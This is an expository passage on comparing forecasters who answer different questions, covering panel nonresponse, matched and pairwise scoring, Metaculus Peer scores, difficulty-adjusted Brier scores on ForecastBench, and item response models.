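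Regular members who skip a round may matter more, because there are more of them. In *A look back at 25 years of the ECB SPF*, Allayioti, Arioli and colleagues report an average of 58 respondents a round from an active panel of 75, which they define as everyone who took part in at least one of the previous eight rounds. If the 17 absent members would have forecast half a point less inflation than the rest, the published average is about 0.11 points higher than the full panel's would have been, enough to hide a small change in expectations or make one appear where there was none.

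Nobody has answered every round in the ECB survey's 25 years, though 16 members have answered more than 90% of them. Without new recruits, the number of respondents would have fallen to about 40. Fixed groups of respondents therefore work well over a few quarters but badly over decades. Some respondents also skip questions, which is called item nonresponse. An average of 58 people forecast for calendar years, but only 51 forecast for periods that start from the latest data, such as the next 12 months. The two series can differ just because different people answered.

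Forecasters also skip rounds for reasons related to their forecasts. *Does uncertainty affect non-response to the European Central Bank's survey* (López-Pérez, 2016) found that fewer forecasters reply when the economy is more uncertain, and that forecasters who are themselves more uncertain seem less likely to reply. One explanation is that forecasting takes more work when the outlook is unclear. The paper concludes that answers may not be missing at random and that the survey's measures of uncertainty could be too low.

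The distortion would be worst in a crisis. Suppose seven panel members report a standard deviation of 0.5 points for their inflation forecasts and three report 1.0, for an average of 0.65. A shock then makes everyone 50% more uncertain, which raises the true average to about 0.98. If the three most uncertain members skip that round, the published average is 0.75, and a central bank using the survey would see a 15% rise in uncertainty instead of 50%.

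### Whether the people who leave are worse forecasters

The evidence is mixed on whether weak forecasters drop out, which would make a panel more accurate over time and its longest-serving members the most reliable. Clements compared newcomers and leavers with others in the same survey round, so that neither group would look worse just because it forecast during a recession. Both groups gave less accurate probabilities for ranges of inflation. Their probabilities for economic growth were about as accurate as the others', but leavers' single-number forecasts of growth were worse.

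The leavers' probability forecasts for inflation were no longer clearly worse once the analysis allowed for lasting differences between individuals. The leavers may have been weaker forecasters all along, rather than making less effort as they prepared to leave.

Capistrán and Timmermann (2008), in *Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts*, tested whether larger past errors made members of the American survey with at least ten forecasts more likely to leave. For most variables they found no significant link, and where they did find one, larger errors often went with a lower chance of leaving. Members who had answered more rounds were less likely to leave, however accurate they had been. On the ECB panel, by contrast, Johnson, Luciani and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation*, found that forecasters who answered more often had smaller errors.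 Part of that pattern could be due to timing, if the occasional respondents happened to take part in quarters when everyone's errors were large.

The safest conclusion is that long service is weak evidence of skill, too weak to justify discarding everyone else's forecasts. It also doesn't show whether the people who left had different expectations, which is what would change the average.

### Combining forecasts from a changing panel

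An organiser could try to improve on a simple average by giving more weight to forecasters with better records. This requires overlapping records, and changing panels have few of them. Capistrán and Timmermann estimated that a frequent member of the American survey who answers one round has an 84% chance of answering the next. At that rate, the chance of answering all of the next 19 rounds is under 4%. In their simulations, methods that needed 20 consecutive forecasts had too few usable forecasters about a third of the time and fell back on the simple average.

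They therefore proposed keeping the simple average and correcting it. A regression on past rounds estimates two numbers, a and b, and the corrected forecast is a + b × average. For example, if the panel's average inflation forecast has always been half a point too high, b is 1 and a is −0.5. This method needs no individual records, so turnover doesn't disrupt it, but it assumes that the panel's bias stays the same as its members change. A version that used the correction only when it clearly improved the fit beat the simple average for nearly half of 14 American economic variables. Most of the more complicated methods did worse than the simple average.

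More than 130 people have taken part in the ECB survey. When some of them are absent, Johnson and colleagues' model estimates the missing forecasts from the ones submitted. If an absent member's forecasts usually moved with a colleague's, most of the absent member's weight passes to that colleague. If they moved with nobody's, the weight goes into a constant term. The model also widens its range of likely outcomes when someone is missing, because it has less information.

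They tested the model on one-year-ahead inflation forecasts over 57 quarters from mid-2010. Its typical error was 7% to 8% smaller than the simple average's. The error was 3% larger than the simple average's when each absent member's last forecast was repeated, 5% larger when the member's own past average was filled in, and 13% larger when people were weighted by past accuracy. The model improved much more on the simple average in estimating the range of likely outcomes. Over the whole period, it gave the inflation rates that occurred about 1.8 times as much probability, on average, as the simple average did.

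Most of that gain came during the pandemic and the surge in inflation that followed, so it depends heavily on one episode. Before that, the model sometimes did worse than the simple average. The test also used only the 16 forecasters who had answered most often, though using 20 gave similar results. Even these forecasters missed many rounds, but choosing them this way excluded most of the people who had taken part only briefly.

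## Comparing forecasters on the questions they share

The simplest way to compare forecasters who answered different questions is to score them only on the questions that all of them answered. *Handling missing forecasts*, the guide to the forecast-scoring software package scoringutils, shows how much difference this can make, using forecasts of weekly Covid-19 cases and deaths in four European countries in 2021. Three of the four models forecast both, while the fourth, UMass-MechBayes, forecast only deaths.

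The error measure is the weighted interval score. Each forecast consists of ranges with probabilities attached, and the score adds the width of the ranges to a penalty for outcomes outside them, so lower is better. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, give the example of a 50% chance that the number will be between 40 and 60. If it turns out to be 30, that range scores 20 for its width and 40 for the miss, or 60 in total. The score is in the same units as the outcome, so errors on tens of thousands of cases produce much larger scores than errors on a few hundred deaths.

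| Mean weighted interval score (lower is better) | Everything the model forecast | Only what all four models forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble (combines many teams' forecasts) | 8,992.6 | 41.3 |
| UMass-MechBayes | 52.7 | 49.6 |
| EpiNow2 | 10,827.4 | 66.6 |
| Baseline (repeats the latest figure) | 14,321.5 | 158.9 |

In the first column, UMass-MechBayes looks about 170 times as accurate as the ensemble. On the shared forecasts, which are all about deaths, its error is 20% larger than the ensemble's.

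This method keeps only 476 of the 887 scores, mostly because UMass-MechBayes never forecast cases. The most selective participant therefore determines which questions are compared, and the second column can't show which of the other three models was best at forecasting cases.

A gap in one model's record can also change the comparison between two others. The ensemble and UMass-MechBayes both made all 128 possible forecasts of deaths, and over that full set UMass-MechBayes's error was 27% larger than the ensemble's. But EpiNow2 missed nine of them, so the shared set has only 119. UMass-MechBayes had done badly on the missing nine, with an average score of about 93, so leaving them out made it look better.

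The software lets users relax the rule by keeping every target that at least a chosen share of the models forecast. A threshold of 75% drops nothing in this example, because three of the four models forecast cases. The averages are then the same misleading ones as in the first column.

The shared set also shrinks quickly as more forecasters take part. If 20 people each answer a random 90% of 500 questions, they have about 61 in common. In the Good Judgment Project, about two-thirds of the possible forecasts were missing. At that rate, five people who each answered a random third of 300 questions would have one or two in common.

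Scoring shared questions stops forecasters from gaining by picking easy ones, but it doesn't remove knowledge selection. Suppose a politics specialist knows the true probabilities in politics and is off by 20 percentage points in economics, while a generalist is off by 10 points in both. If the specialist answers only politics questions, the two are compared only on politics, and the specialist wins by 0.01 on the Brier score. If both had answered equal numbers of questions on each subject, the specialist would have lost by 0.01.

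### Matched samples in hurricane forecasting

Meteorologists have long compared forecasts on matched cases, which they call a homogeneous sample. The US National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Cyclone Forecast Verification 1975* has a table under that heading. The center had more than 140 forecasts from some of its models that year, but the matched sample had only 38 cases, and only 19 for forecasts three days ahead.

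*Tropical Cyclone Forecast Verification 1978* labels its matched sample "All except MFM". The MFM model had made only ten forecasts, so including it would have cut the sample from 29 cases to ten at most. The other models shared only seven three-day forecasts, and those seven were unusually easy. CLIPER, a simple model based on how past storms behaved and how the current one is moving, missed by an average of 267 nautical miles on the seven, compared with 398 on all 41 of its three-day forecasts. A matched sample allows a fair comparison between the models in it, but their average errors on it can be a poor guide to how well they usually do.

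The agency still uses matched samples and requires a minimum level of participation. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) included a model in the comparison for the 2025 Atlantic season only if it was available at least two-thirds of the time. Google DeepMind's model qualified, and its forecasts of storms' paths were slightly better than the official ones up to three days ahead. But it wasn't available early in the season, so the comparison leaves out the first two storms for every model.

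Different seasons have no storms in common, so the agency compares them through a baseline. It runs CLIPER on the same storms as the official forecasts and reports

skill = 100 × (CLIPER's error − official error) ÷ CLIPER's error.

In 2025 the official track forecasts two days ahead had a skill of 72%, meaning their error was 72% smaller than CLIPER's. CLIPER's error is a better measure of difficulty for some forecasts than for others. From 1990 to 2009, it explained 67% of the year-to-year variance in the official errors one day ahead, but only 23% five days ahead.

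Matching works well for hurricanes partly because the models don't choose their storms. A model may miss a storm because it wasn't finished yet or a computer failed, and neither has much to do with how hard the storm is to forecast. *EnergyBench* (2026), a benchmark of forecasts for European power markets, uses the same reasoning to justify leaving failed forecasts out of its scores. It defends this only because its own team runs every model, so no entrant can choose which days to forecast. People in forecasting tournaments choose their questions, so matching can't offer the same assurance about them.

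### Comparing forecasters two at a time

An evaluator can keep more of the data by comparing each pair of forecasters on the questions both answered. Cramer and colleagues did this for the US Covid-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly forecasts from dozens of teams for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The teams started at different times and covered different places. Raw averages would have favoured models that included small territories such as Guam, where a forecast of few or no deaths was often right.

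Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, set out the calculation. For M models, it has three steps:

r(i, j) = model i's mean score ÷ model j's mean score, on the forecasts both made

θ(i) = [r(i, 1) × r(i, 2) × … × r(i, M)]^(1/M)

relative skill of i = θ(i) ÷ θ(baseline)

The second step takes the geometric mean of the M ratios by multiplying them together and taking the M-th root. One of these is the model's ratio with itself, which is 1. The third step scales the results so that the baseline's relative skill is 1, and values below 1 are better than the baseline.

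*Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) gives the ratios for the European example. For deaths, EpiNow2's mean score was 0.42 times the baseline's, 1.34 times UMass-MechBayes's and 1.61 times the ensemble's. The geometric mean is (0.42 × 1.34 × 1.61 × 1)^(1/4) = 0.98. The same calculation for the baseline gives 2.30, so EpiNow2's relative skill is 0.98 ÷ 2.30 = 0.43. EpiNow2's nine missing forecasts affect only its own comparisons, so the ensemble and UMass-MechBayes are compared on all 128 forecasts.

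The geometric mean suits ratios because ratios of one half and 2 cancel out, as *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for time series models, explains. Their ordinary average is 1.25, so if two models each beat the other by a factor of two on one task, each would look worse than the other. The choice may matter little in practice, since Ray and colleagues found that an ordinary average barely changed the results for the US hub. They also note that if nobody misses a forecast, the whole calculation reduces to the model's mean score divided by the baseline's.

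The US evaluation compared 28 models over 79 weeks. The ensemble had a relative skill of 0.61, so its error was 39% smaller than the baseline's after adjusting for difficulty. Eighteen models, including the ensemble, beat the baseline.

Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, used the method for a similar reason in Europe. They built thousands of ensembles from different sets of models, and the ensembles weren't all available on the same dates. Errors are smaller when few people are ill, so an ensemble available mostly in quiet weeks would have had an unfairly low average error.

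### When two forecasters barely overlap

If two models have no forecasts in common, there is no ratio to calculate. Bosse and colleagues' software leaves out such pairs, so UMass-MechBayes gets no rating for cases. They recommend comparing only models that have made at least half of the possible forecasts, since any two that have each made more than half must have some in common.

A small overlap can distort the comparison more than no overlap, because every ratio counts equally in the geometric mean, whether it comes from three shared forecasts or 3,000. Suppose a model and four rivals are equally good, so every ratio should be 1. If the model shares only three forecasts with one rival and happens to do four times worse on them, its geometric mean rises to 4^(1/5) = 1.32, and it looks 32% worse than it is.

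Cramer and colleagues reduced this risk by requiring forecasts for at least 25 of 51 locations in at least 47 of the 79 weeks. Any two models that met the weekly requirement had to share at least 15 weeks. In practice they shared far more. Even the least active of the 28 models made 9,660 of a possible 15,800 forecasts for US states, and any two models had at least 4,000 in common. Cramer and colleagues found that the rankings barely changed under other entry requirements, but they acknowledge that such rules may exclude valuable models that covered only a few places or weeks.

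Pairwise comparison also relies on indirect evidence. If one model forecast only in summer and another only in winter, the estimate of their relative skill depends on how each did against a third model that forecast all year. This is fair only if the third model was about equally good in both seasons, allowing for how hard each season was to forecast. If it was much weaker in winter, the winter model gets a better rating because it was compared with weaker forecasts.

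Some benchmarks count wins instead of averaging ratios. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), another benchmark for time series models, ranks each model by how often it beats each of the others on the data they share. *fev-bench* lists two weaknesses of win rates: they ignore the size of each win, and they change when new models join. According to *EnergyBench*, which converts wins into chess-style ratings, several near-identical entries can also reduce one another's wins and those of every other model.

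Ranking forecasters only by how often they came first would be even worse. In the US Covid evaluation, the ensemble was the most accurate model overall and ranked in the top half on more than 75% of the outcomes it forecast. But it made the single best forecast less often than any other model, so this method would have ranked it last.

### The Peer score

Bosse and colleagues point out that dividing one mean score by another works only if all the scores have the same sign. Log scores on Metaculus can be positive or negative when the question is about a quantity, and the site's Peer score uses subtraction instead. If a forecaster gave probability p to what happened,

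Peer score = 100 × (ln p − average of the other forecasters' log scores).

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which tests an AI forecasting system, gives an equivalent formula, 100 × ln(p ÷ g), where g is the geometric mean of the probabilities the others gave to what happened.

Suppose three people forecast the same event:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Log score if it happens | Peer score if it happens | Peer score if it doesn't |
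|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | −0.22 | +49.0 | −89.6 |
| Ben | 60% | −0.51 | +5.9 | +14.4 |
| Carla | 40% | −0.92 | −54.9 | +75.2 |

If the event happens, Ben and Carla's log scores average −0.71. Ana's is 0.49 higher, so her Peer score is +49. The three Peer scores add up to zero, as they do on every question. Ben's Peer score is positive whether or not the event happens, because his forecast is the average of the other two, which is the forecast a copier would choose.

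The subtraction removes difficulty that everyone shares. If a question's uncertainty lowers everyone's log score by 0.3, the forecaster's score and the average of the others' scores fall by the same amount, so Peer scores don't change. If the other participants also knew the true probabilities, the two equally skilled forecasters in the first section's example would both get a Peer score of zero on every question they answered.

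### How the other participants affect a Peer score

A Peer score depends on who else answered. If the event happens, Ana's 80% forecast earns +49 against Ben and Carla, but it would earn −9 against rivals who said 85% and 90%. Forecasters can therefore gain by choosing questions that attract weak rivals, as they can on Good Judgment Open.

A forecaster's score can also change when other people skip a question. If Carla hadn't answered and the event happened, Ana's score would drop from +49 to +29 and Ben's from +6 to −29, although neither had changed their forecast. The extreme case is an agent with no rivals on a question. *FutureSim* (2026), a test in which AI agents forecast replayed world events, then treats the rivals' average as zero, so the agent keeps its whole score for that day.

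Sempere and Lawsen describe how a dishonest forecaster could exploit this by creating fake accounts that make bad forecasts on the questions she has answered. Suppose Ana uses one fake account to forecast 1% and another to forecast 99%, so that one of them is bound to be badly wrong. Her Peer score rises from +49 to +129 if the event happens, and from −90 to −10 if it doesn't. The scheme works best on questions that few others answer, because the fake accounts also raise the scores of real rivals who answered the same questions.

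### Why skipping can still pay

In its current tournaments, Metaculus ranks people by the sum of their Peer scores, and a question they didn't forecast counts as 0. Anyone who expects to do worse than the other participants on a question can therefore expect a higher total by skipping it.

Suppose a company's employees are forecasting whether it will launch a product this month, and they already know the answer. They give 90% to the correct outcome. An outsider who knows nothing honestly forecasts 50% and scores 100 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.9) = −59 whether or not the launch happens. Skipping the question scores 0. An outsider who could see the employees' forecasts could copy them and also score 0, so the incentive to skip is strongest while Metaculus is hiding the crowd's forecast.

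Peer scores on a question add up to zero, so someone has a negative expected score unless everyone is equally good. Suppose three people have expected log scores of −0.4, −0.5 and −0.6 on a question, which makes their expected Peer scores +15, 0 and −15. If the third person skips, the other two can expect +10 and −10. The second person now has a reason to skip too, which would leave the best forecaster with nobody to be compared with. Real forecasters don't know their expected scores so precisely, and many overrate themselves, which probably keeps more of them answering.

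Metaculus offsets some of this through its prizes, which are proportional to the square of a person's total Peer score if the total is positive. Metaculus says squaring encourages people to forecast every question and to start early. It can also make a question with an expected Peer score of 0 worth answering. For example, someone with a total of 100 might be equally likely to gain or lose 60 points on one more question. The square of their total is 10,000 if they skip it and averages (160² + 40²) ÷ 2 = 13,600 if they answer, so answering raises their expected prize by about a third. Squaring also gives people a reason to take risks with their forecasts, but Metaculus considers the rule essentially proper for tournaments with enough independent questions.

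Metaculus introduced the site-wide Peer leaderboard to recognise people who research a few questions deeply. It averages the scores instead, which again rewards forecasters for skipping questions where they expect to beat others by only a small margin.

### Relative Brier scores

A relative Brier score makes the same kind of comparison with Brier scores. Sempere and Lawsen's paper contains two versions of it. One subtracts the Brier score of the crowd's combined forecast from the forecaster's, and the other subtracts the average of the other forecasters' Brier scores. Lower is better in both. If the event in the earlier example happens, the scores are:

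| Forecaster | Forecast | Brier score | Minus the others' average score | Minus the score of the average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 0.04 | −0.22 | −0.12 |
| Ben | 60% | 0.16 | −0.04 | 0 |
| Carla | 40% | 0.36 | +0.26 | +0.20 |

The first version works like the Peer score and adds up to zero. The second is harder to do well on, because the average forecast of 60% has a Brier score of 0.16, while the three people's scores average 0.19. Ben beats the other two on average but only ties with the crowd. Likewise, someone with a positive Peer score on Metaculus may have done worse than the site's published crowd forecast, which usually has a positive Peer score too. The site's older Relative score was stricter because it compared people with the median forecast.

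Logarithms also make the Peer score more sensitive to forecasts near 0% and 100%. Suppose a forecaster knows the true probability and everyone else's forecast is 10 points too low. The forecaster's expected relative Brier score is −0.01 whether the true probability is 60% or 95%, but their expected Peer score is 2.0 at 60% and 5.1 at 95%. Even after the shared difficulty cancels out, a forecaster can expect a higher Peer score by choosing near-certain questions the crowd gets wrong than by choosing uncertain questions where the crowd's error is the same size.

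One rival's bad mistake also affects a Peer score more than a relative Brier score. If Carla had said 1% instead of 40% and the event had happened, Ana's Peer score would have risen from +49 to +233, while her relative Brier score would have improved from −0.22 to −0.53.

Researchers who study forecasting skill often go further and divide by the spread of scores on each question. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* subtracts the question's mean Brier score from each forecaster's score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the scores. This stops a few questions with widely scattered scores from dominating the average, but it makes trivial differences look large when forecasters nearly agree. If three people forecast 81%, 80% and 79% and the event happens, the first is 1.2 standard deviations better than the mean, despite being only one point closer than the second. In the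 example above, Ana is only 1.1 standard deviations better than the mean, even though she was 20 points closer than Ben.

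## Estimating how hard each question was

Peer scores and relative Brier scores compare a forecaster with whoever else answered the question, so anyone looks better against weak rivals. Statisticians get round this by estimating how good each forecaster is and how hard each question was at the same time. The simplest method is the two-way fixed effects model, or two-way model for short:

score = forecaster effect + question effect + noise

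The question effect is the part of the score shared by everyone who answers, including luck. If most people give an event a 10% chance and it happens, they score badly and the question counts as hard, even if it looked easy beforehand. The forecaster effect is how much a person's scores tend to differ from other people's on the same questions.

### One shared question

Suppose X and Y have one question in common and get these Brier scores, where lower is better:

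| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.05 | 0.10 | skipped | 0.075 |
| Y | skipped | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

X's average is better by 0.145, but X was only 0.04 better on question 2, which both answered. The two-way model therefore estimates the difference between the two people as 0.04. If X's effect is 0 and Y's is 0.04, question effects of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.26 reproduce all four scores exactly. The other 0.105 of the raw gap comes from the questions, because Y answered the hard one and X answered the easy one.

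The model also estimates scores for the skipped questions, giving X 0.26 on question 3 and Y 0.09 on question 1. With these included, X averages 0.137 and Y averages 0.177.

A common shortcut is to subtract each question's average score from everyone's score on it, as *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) does to compare AI forecasting systems. In the example, this gives a gap of only 0.02. Only X answered question 1 and only Y answered question 3, so the shortcut compares each of them with themselves there. The shortcut does little harm when dozens of systems answer every question, but it can be badly misleading when few do.

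The model can compare X and Y even if they have no questions in common. If X beats a third forecaster, Z, by 0.03 on the questions X and Z share, and Z beats Y by 0.01 on the questions Z and Y share, the model puts X ahead of Y by 0.04. It uses all such comparisons at once and gives more weight to those based on more shared questions, so a pair with only three questions in common can't distort the ranking as it can in the pairwise method of the Covid-19 hubs.

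If no chain of shared questions connects two groups of forecasters, the model can't compare them. Merkle and colleagues suggest starting newcomers on practice questions that everyone else has already answered, or relying on a core of committed forecasters who answer every question.

### How ForecastBench adjusts its scores

ForecastBench is a public test of AI forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Every two weeks it issues 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program writes from public data, such as whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh will still hold a particular world record on a given date. The other half are "market questions", which come from forecasting sites such as Metaculus and from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability.

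The Institute first ranked forecasters by their raw Brier scores. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, explain that this stopped working once forecasters answered different questions. A group of superforecasters had answered one set in July 2024, and each new AI model answered whatever was open after its release. The Institute therefore switched to a difficulty-adjusted score, which *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* writes as

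adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty of all questions.

If we use the question effects from the example as the difficulties, X's adjusted average is 0.075 − 0.075 + 0.137 = 0.137, and Y's is 0.22 − 0.18 + 0.137 = 0.177. Using the model to fill in the gaps gave the same averages.

ForecastBench estimates the difficulty of dataset questions with the two-way model. For market questions on its main leaderboard, it uses the squared error of the market price as the difficulty. If the price is 30% and the event doesn't happen, the difficulty is 0.09. A forecaster who said 20% has a Brier score of 0.04, which is 0.05 better than the market's. If the event does happen, the market's squared error is 0.49 and the forecaster's is 0.64, so the forecaster's score is 0.15 worse.

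The market has a price on every question, so all the forecasters can be compared directly through it. A forecaster's adjusted score on market questions is then their margin over the market plus a constant.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by Vaticinus Research, a developer of forecasting systems, proves that subtracting the market's error before estimating the question effects leaves the two-way model's ranking unchanged. The market's error on a question is the same for everyone who answered it, so the question effect absorbs it. ForecastBench's market adjustment is different because it uses the market's error instead of an estimated question effect.

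### Long chains and changing averages

The two-way model assumes that a forecaster who links two periods was equally good in both, which is doubtful for an AI model whose training data stop at a fixed date. Suppose one AI model links the 2024 questions to the 2025 questions, but its scores get 0.01 worse because its knowledge is out of date. The two-way model attributes the decline to the questions, so the 2025 questions look 0.01 harder than they were, and every newcomer in 2025 looks 0.01 better. ForecastBench limits this problem by dropping AI models from its difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past the end of their training data.

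An error of 0.01 would have mattered in the comparison between superforecasters and GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model released in February 2025. The superforecasters had an adjusted score of 0.081 and GPT-4.5 had 0.101. Bastani and colleagues note that the two shared no questions and that the comparison relies on other models to link them. If two links each had a standard error of 0.01, the standard error of the chain would be 0.014, and a gap of 0.02 could easily be chance. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that such comparisons aren't head-to-head. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

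The last term in the formula, the average difficulty, causes another problem. Since March 2026 the Institute has published adjusted scores as a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score).

Always forecasting 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of ForecastBench's published data, reports that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, even though they made no new forecasts and their margin over the market stayed at 0.0173. The pool of questions had become harder, and the average difficulty added to everyone's score had risen by 37%, from about 0.056 to 0.077. Index values from different dates therefore aren't comparable, although the ranking on any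 one date is unaffected.

The square root also changes forecasters' incentives. Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the index was strictly proper because it ranks people in the same order as the Brier score, but they withdrew the claim in March 2026. On a single question, someone who thinks an event is 70% likely expects an index of 58 if they forecast 70%, but an index of 70 if they forecast 100%. Over hundreds of questions, the incentive to exaggerate almost disappears because one forecast barely moves the average under the square root.

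### Tests on simulated forecasters

Nobody knows real forecasters' true skill, so the Institute tested its method on simulated forecasters. Dominus quotes the rank correlations between each method's ranking and the true ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The last column converts them into the chance that a method ranks two randomly chosen forecasters in the right order, assuming that skill and scores roughly follow bell curves.

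| Method | Rank correlation with true skill | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 | 87% |
| Peer score | 0.81 | 81% |
| Absolute Brier Skill Score (improvement over a reference forecast) | 0.78 | 79% |
| Raw Brier score | 0.64 | 73% |

Adjusting for difficulty cuts the share of pairs in the wrong order from 27% to 13%. Some of the simulations partly tested the market shortcut by using questions whose difficulty for the market and for the forecasters differed more than usual. But simulated forecasters have only the kinds of specialised knowledge that their designers give them, so these results are better evidence about unequal difficulty than about knowledge selection.

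On real data, the Institute could check only whether its rankings were stable. After 50 days of questions, the correlation of rankings on market questions levels off at about 0.8 to 0.9, and about 70% of the models in the top quarter stay there. The Institute therefore waits 50 days before adding a new model to the main leaderboard.

### Item response models

Educational testers face the same problem when students sit different exams. Their basic tool, the Rasch model, gives each student an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and sets the chance p of a correct answer by

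ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = θ − δ.

A student whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%. This is still a two-way model, because it adds one number for the person and one for the question, but on a different scale.

The next model up also gives each question a discrimination, a number that multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty. With a discrimination of 3, a student whose ability is one unit above the question's difficulty has a 95% chance of getting it right. With a discrimination of 0.3, the chance is 57%, so the question does little to separate stronger students from weaker ones. In a forecasting tournament, this model allows the gap between two forecasters to be wide on some questions and narrow on others, which the two-way model doesn't.

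In their 2016 paper, Merkle and colleagues adapted this approach to probabilities. They took the probability each person gave to what actually happened, stretched it onto a scale without upper or lower limits, and modelled it as

stretched forecast = easiness of the question at that time + discrimination × ability + noise.

They fitted the model to 241 members of the Good Judgment Project who had answered nearly all of 133 yes-or-no questions. To test it, they deleted a random 30% of the forecasts and predicted them from the rest. The model explained about 43% of the variation in the deleted forecasts. Even among these keen forecasters, who were answering the same questions, the question alone explained more of the variation (about 15%) than the forecaster alone (about 5%).

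They also checked whether ten forecasts were enough to identify a good newcomer. Ability estimates from ten forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.73 with estimates from 66 later ones. The correlation was 0.48 for average Brier scores and 0.59 for Brier scores standardised question by question. But the test compared each measure only with its own later values, so it shows that the ability estimates are consistent but does not necessarily show that they measure accuracy.

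In a harder test, Bo and colleagues took 130 people who forecast in all of the project's first four years. They used these people's records from the first three years to predict their average Brier scores in the fourth, which covered 58,888 new forecasts.

| Measure from years 1 to 3 | Share of the variation in year-4 Brier scores explained |
|---|---|
| Bo and colleagues' item response estimate | 39% |
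| Past Brier score | 37% |
| Merkle and colleagues' ability estimate | 7% |
| All three together | 42% |

A plausible reason Merkle and colleagues' estimate did poorly is that their ability scale isn't a proper score. It rewards bold forecasts heavily when they're right and penalizes them only lightly when they're wrong. Its rank correlation with people's *median* Brier score was −0.84, but with their average Brier score it was only −0.43, because a few very bad forecasts worsen the average but barely change the median. Merkle and colleagues found this treatment of bold forecasters appealing, but someone who has to act on the forecasts may not.

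Bo and colleagues built the Brier score into their model instead. They rounded each forecast to the nearest of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, so that only six scores were possible, and made the chance of each score s proportional to

exp[a × (1 − s) × (θ − b − ρ)],

where θ is the forecaster's expertise, a is the question's discrimination, b is its difficulty, and ρ is a constant for each possible score. Leaving ρ aside, a forecaster one unit above the question's difficulty is 7.4 times as likely to get the best score as the worst when a is 2, but only 1.2 times as likely when a is 0.2. The expertise estimate then depends on a weighted sum of the forecaster's Brier scores, with each question's discrimination as its weight.

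These weights ranged from 0.04 to 10.43, so one question could count about 260 times as much as another. The 22 of 157 questions that fitted the model worst had an average weight of 0.3, compared with 2.29 overall, and the status quo had changed in a disproportionate number of them. Bo and colleagues regard some of these events as inherently unpredictable, which would justify ignoring them. But if a few people are good at predicting change, that skill counts for little in the model.

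Estimating discrimination also takes a lot of data. *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, which applies item response models to a short test of forecasting ability, fixed every question's discrimination at 1 because reliable estimates needed a larger sample.

A gain of two percentage points over the past Brier score is small for such complex models. But these were the project's most active members, who had answered nearly everything, so there was little selection to correct. The models should help more when people answer different questions. Merkle and colleagues chose these 241 people because the full data probably weren't missing at random.

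Bo and colleagues did test the model with more answers missing. They simulated 300 forecasters with known expertise, deleted 20% to 80% of their answers, and compared the model's estimates with the true values. The correlation between the two was 0.97 with complete data. With 80% of answers missing, it was 0.88 when the gaps were random and 0.85 when they depended on how good the forecaster was. They also refitted the model to 393 real forecasters, with 40% of the answers missing. For the 205 people in both samples, the new estimates correlated at 0.92 with the earlier ones.

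That is reassuring, but in the simulation the gaps depended on a person's *overall* expertise. The artificial forecasters never skipped a question because they knew less about that one, which is the kind of gap most likely to mislead the model. (Merkle and colleagues' later model, which adds people's choice of questions, is a partial answer.)

### Difficulty that changes over time

A question usually gets easier as its deadline approaches, so a single difficulty estimate can't be fair to both early and late forecasters. Merkle and colleagues let each question's easiness change with the number of days left, and found that all but one of their questions became easier. Bo and colleagues didn't account for time, so their expertise estimates can still favour people who forecast late.

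An evaluator can also measure a question's difficulty at the time of each forecast. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which describes the Prophet Arena benchmark, uses the market price when the forecast was made as a rough guide to how predictable the event was then. It drops forecasts from the last three hours, when access to the latest news matters more than reasoning. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* compares each forecast with the median of the previous 11 from other people, which works even without a market. Like a Peer score, though, the result depends on how good those other forecasts were.

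### When a forecaster's advantage depends on the question

The two-way model assumes that X's advantage over Y is the same on every question. Suppose instead that question 2 was about X's own profession, and that Y would have beaten X by 0.03 on both of the others. The full set of scores would then be:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.160 |
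| Y | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.153 |

Y is slightly better overall, but the model still puts X ahead by 0.04 on all three questions because the four observed scores haven't changed. The mistake wouldn't show up in the data. More data wouldn't help if the only questions both X and Y answered were still about X's profession. Having 500 such questions would make the estimate very precise but leave the error just as large.

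The model works better when a generalist answers the same questions as the specialists. In the earlier example, politics specialists who answered only hard politics questions averaged 0.240, and economics specialists who answered only easy economics questions averaged 0.048, though they were equally skilled. The two groups have no questions in common. If a generalist answers all 100 questions and is off by 20 percentage points every time, each group beats the generalist by 0.04, so the model correctly rates the groups as equal. But it also implies that the politics specialists would beat the generalist by 0.04 on economics, where they would actually do no better. The adjustment therefore corrects for question difficulty but not for specialised knowledge.

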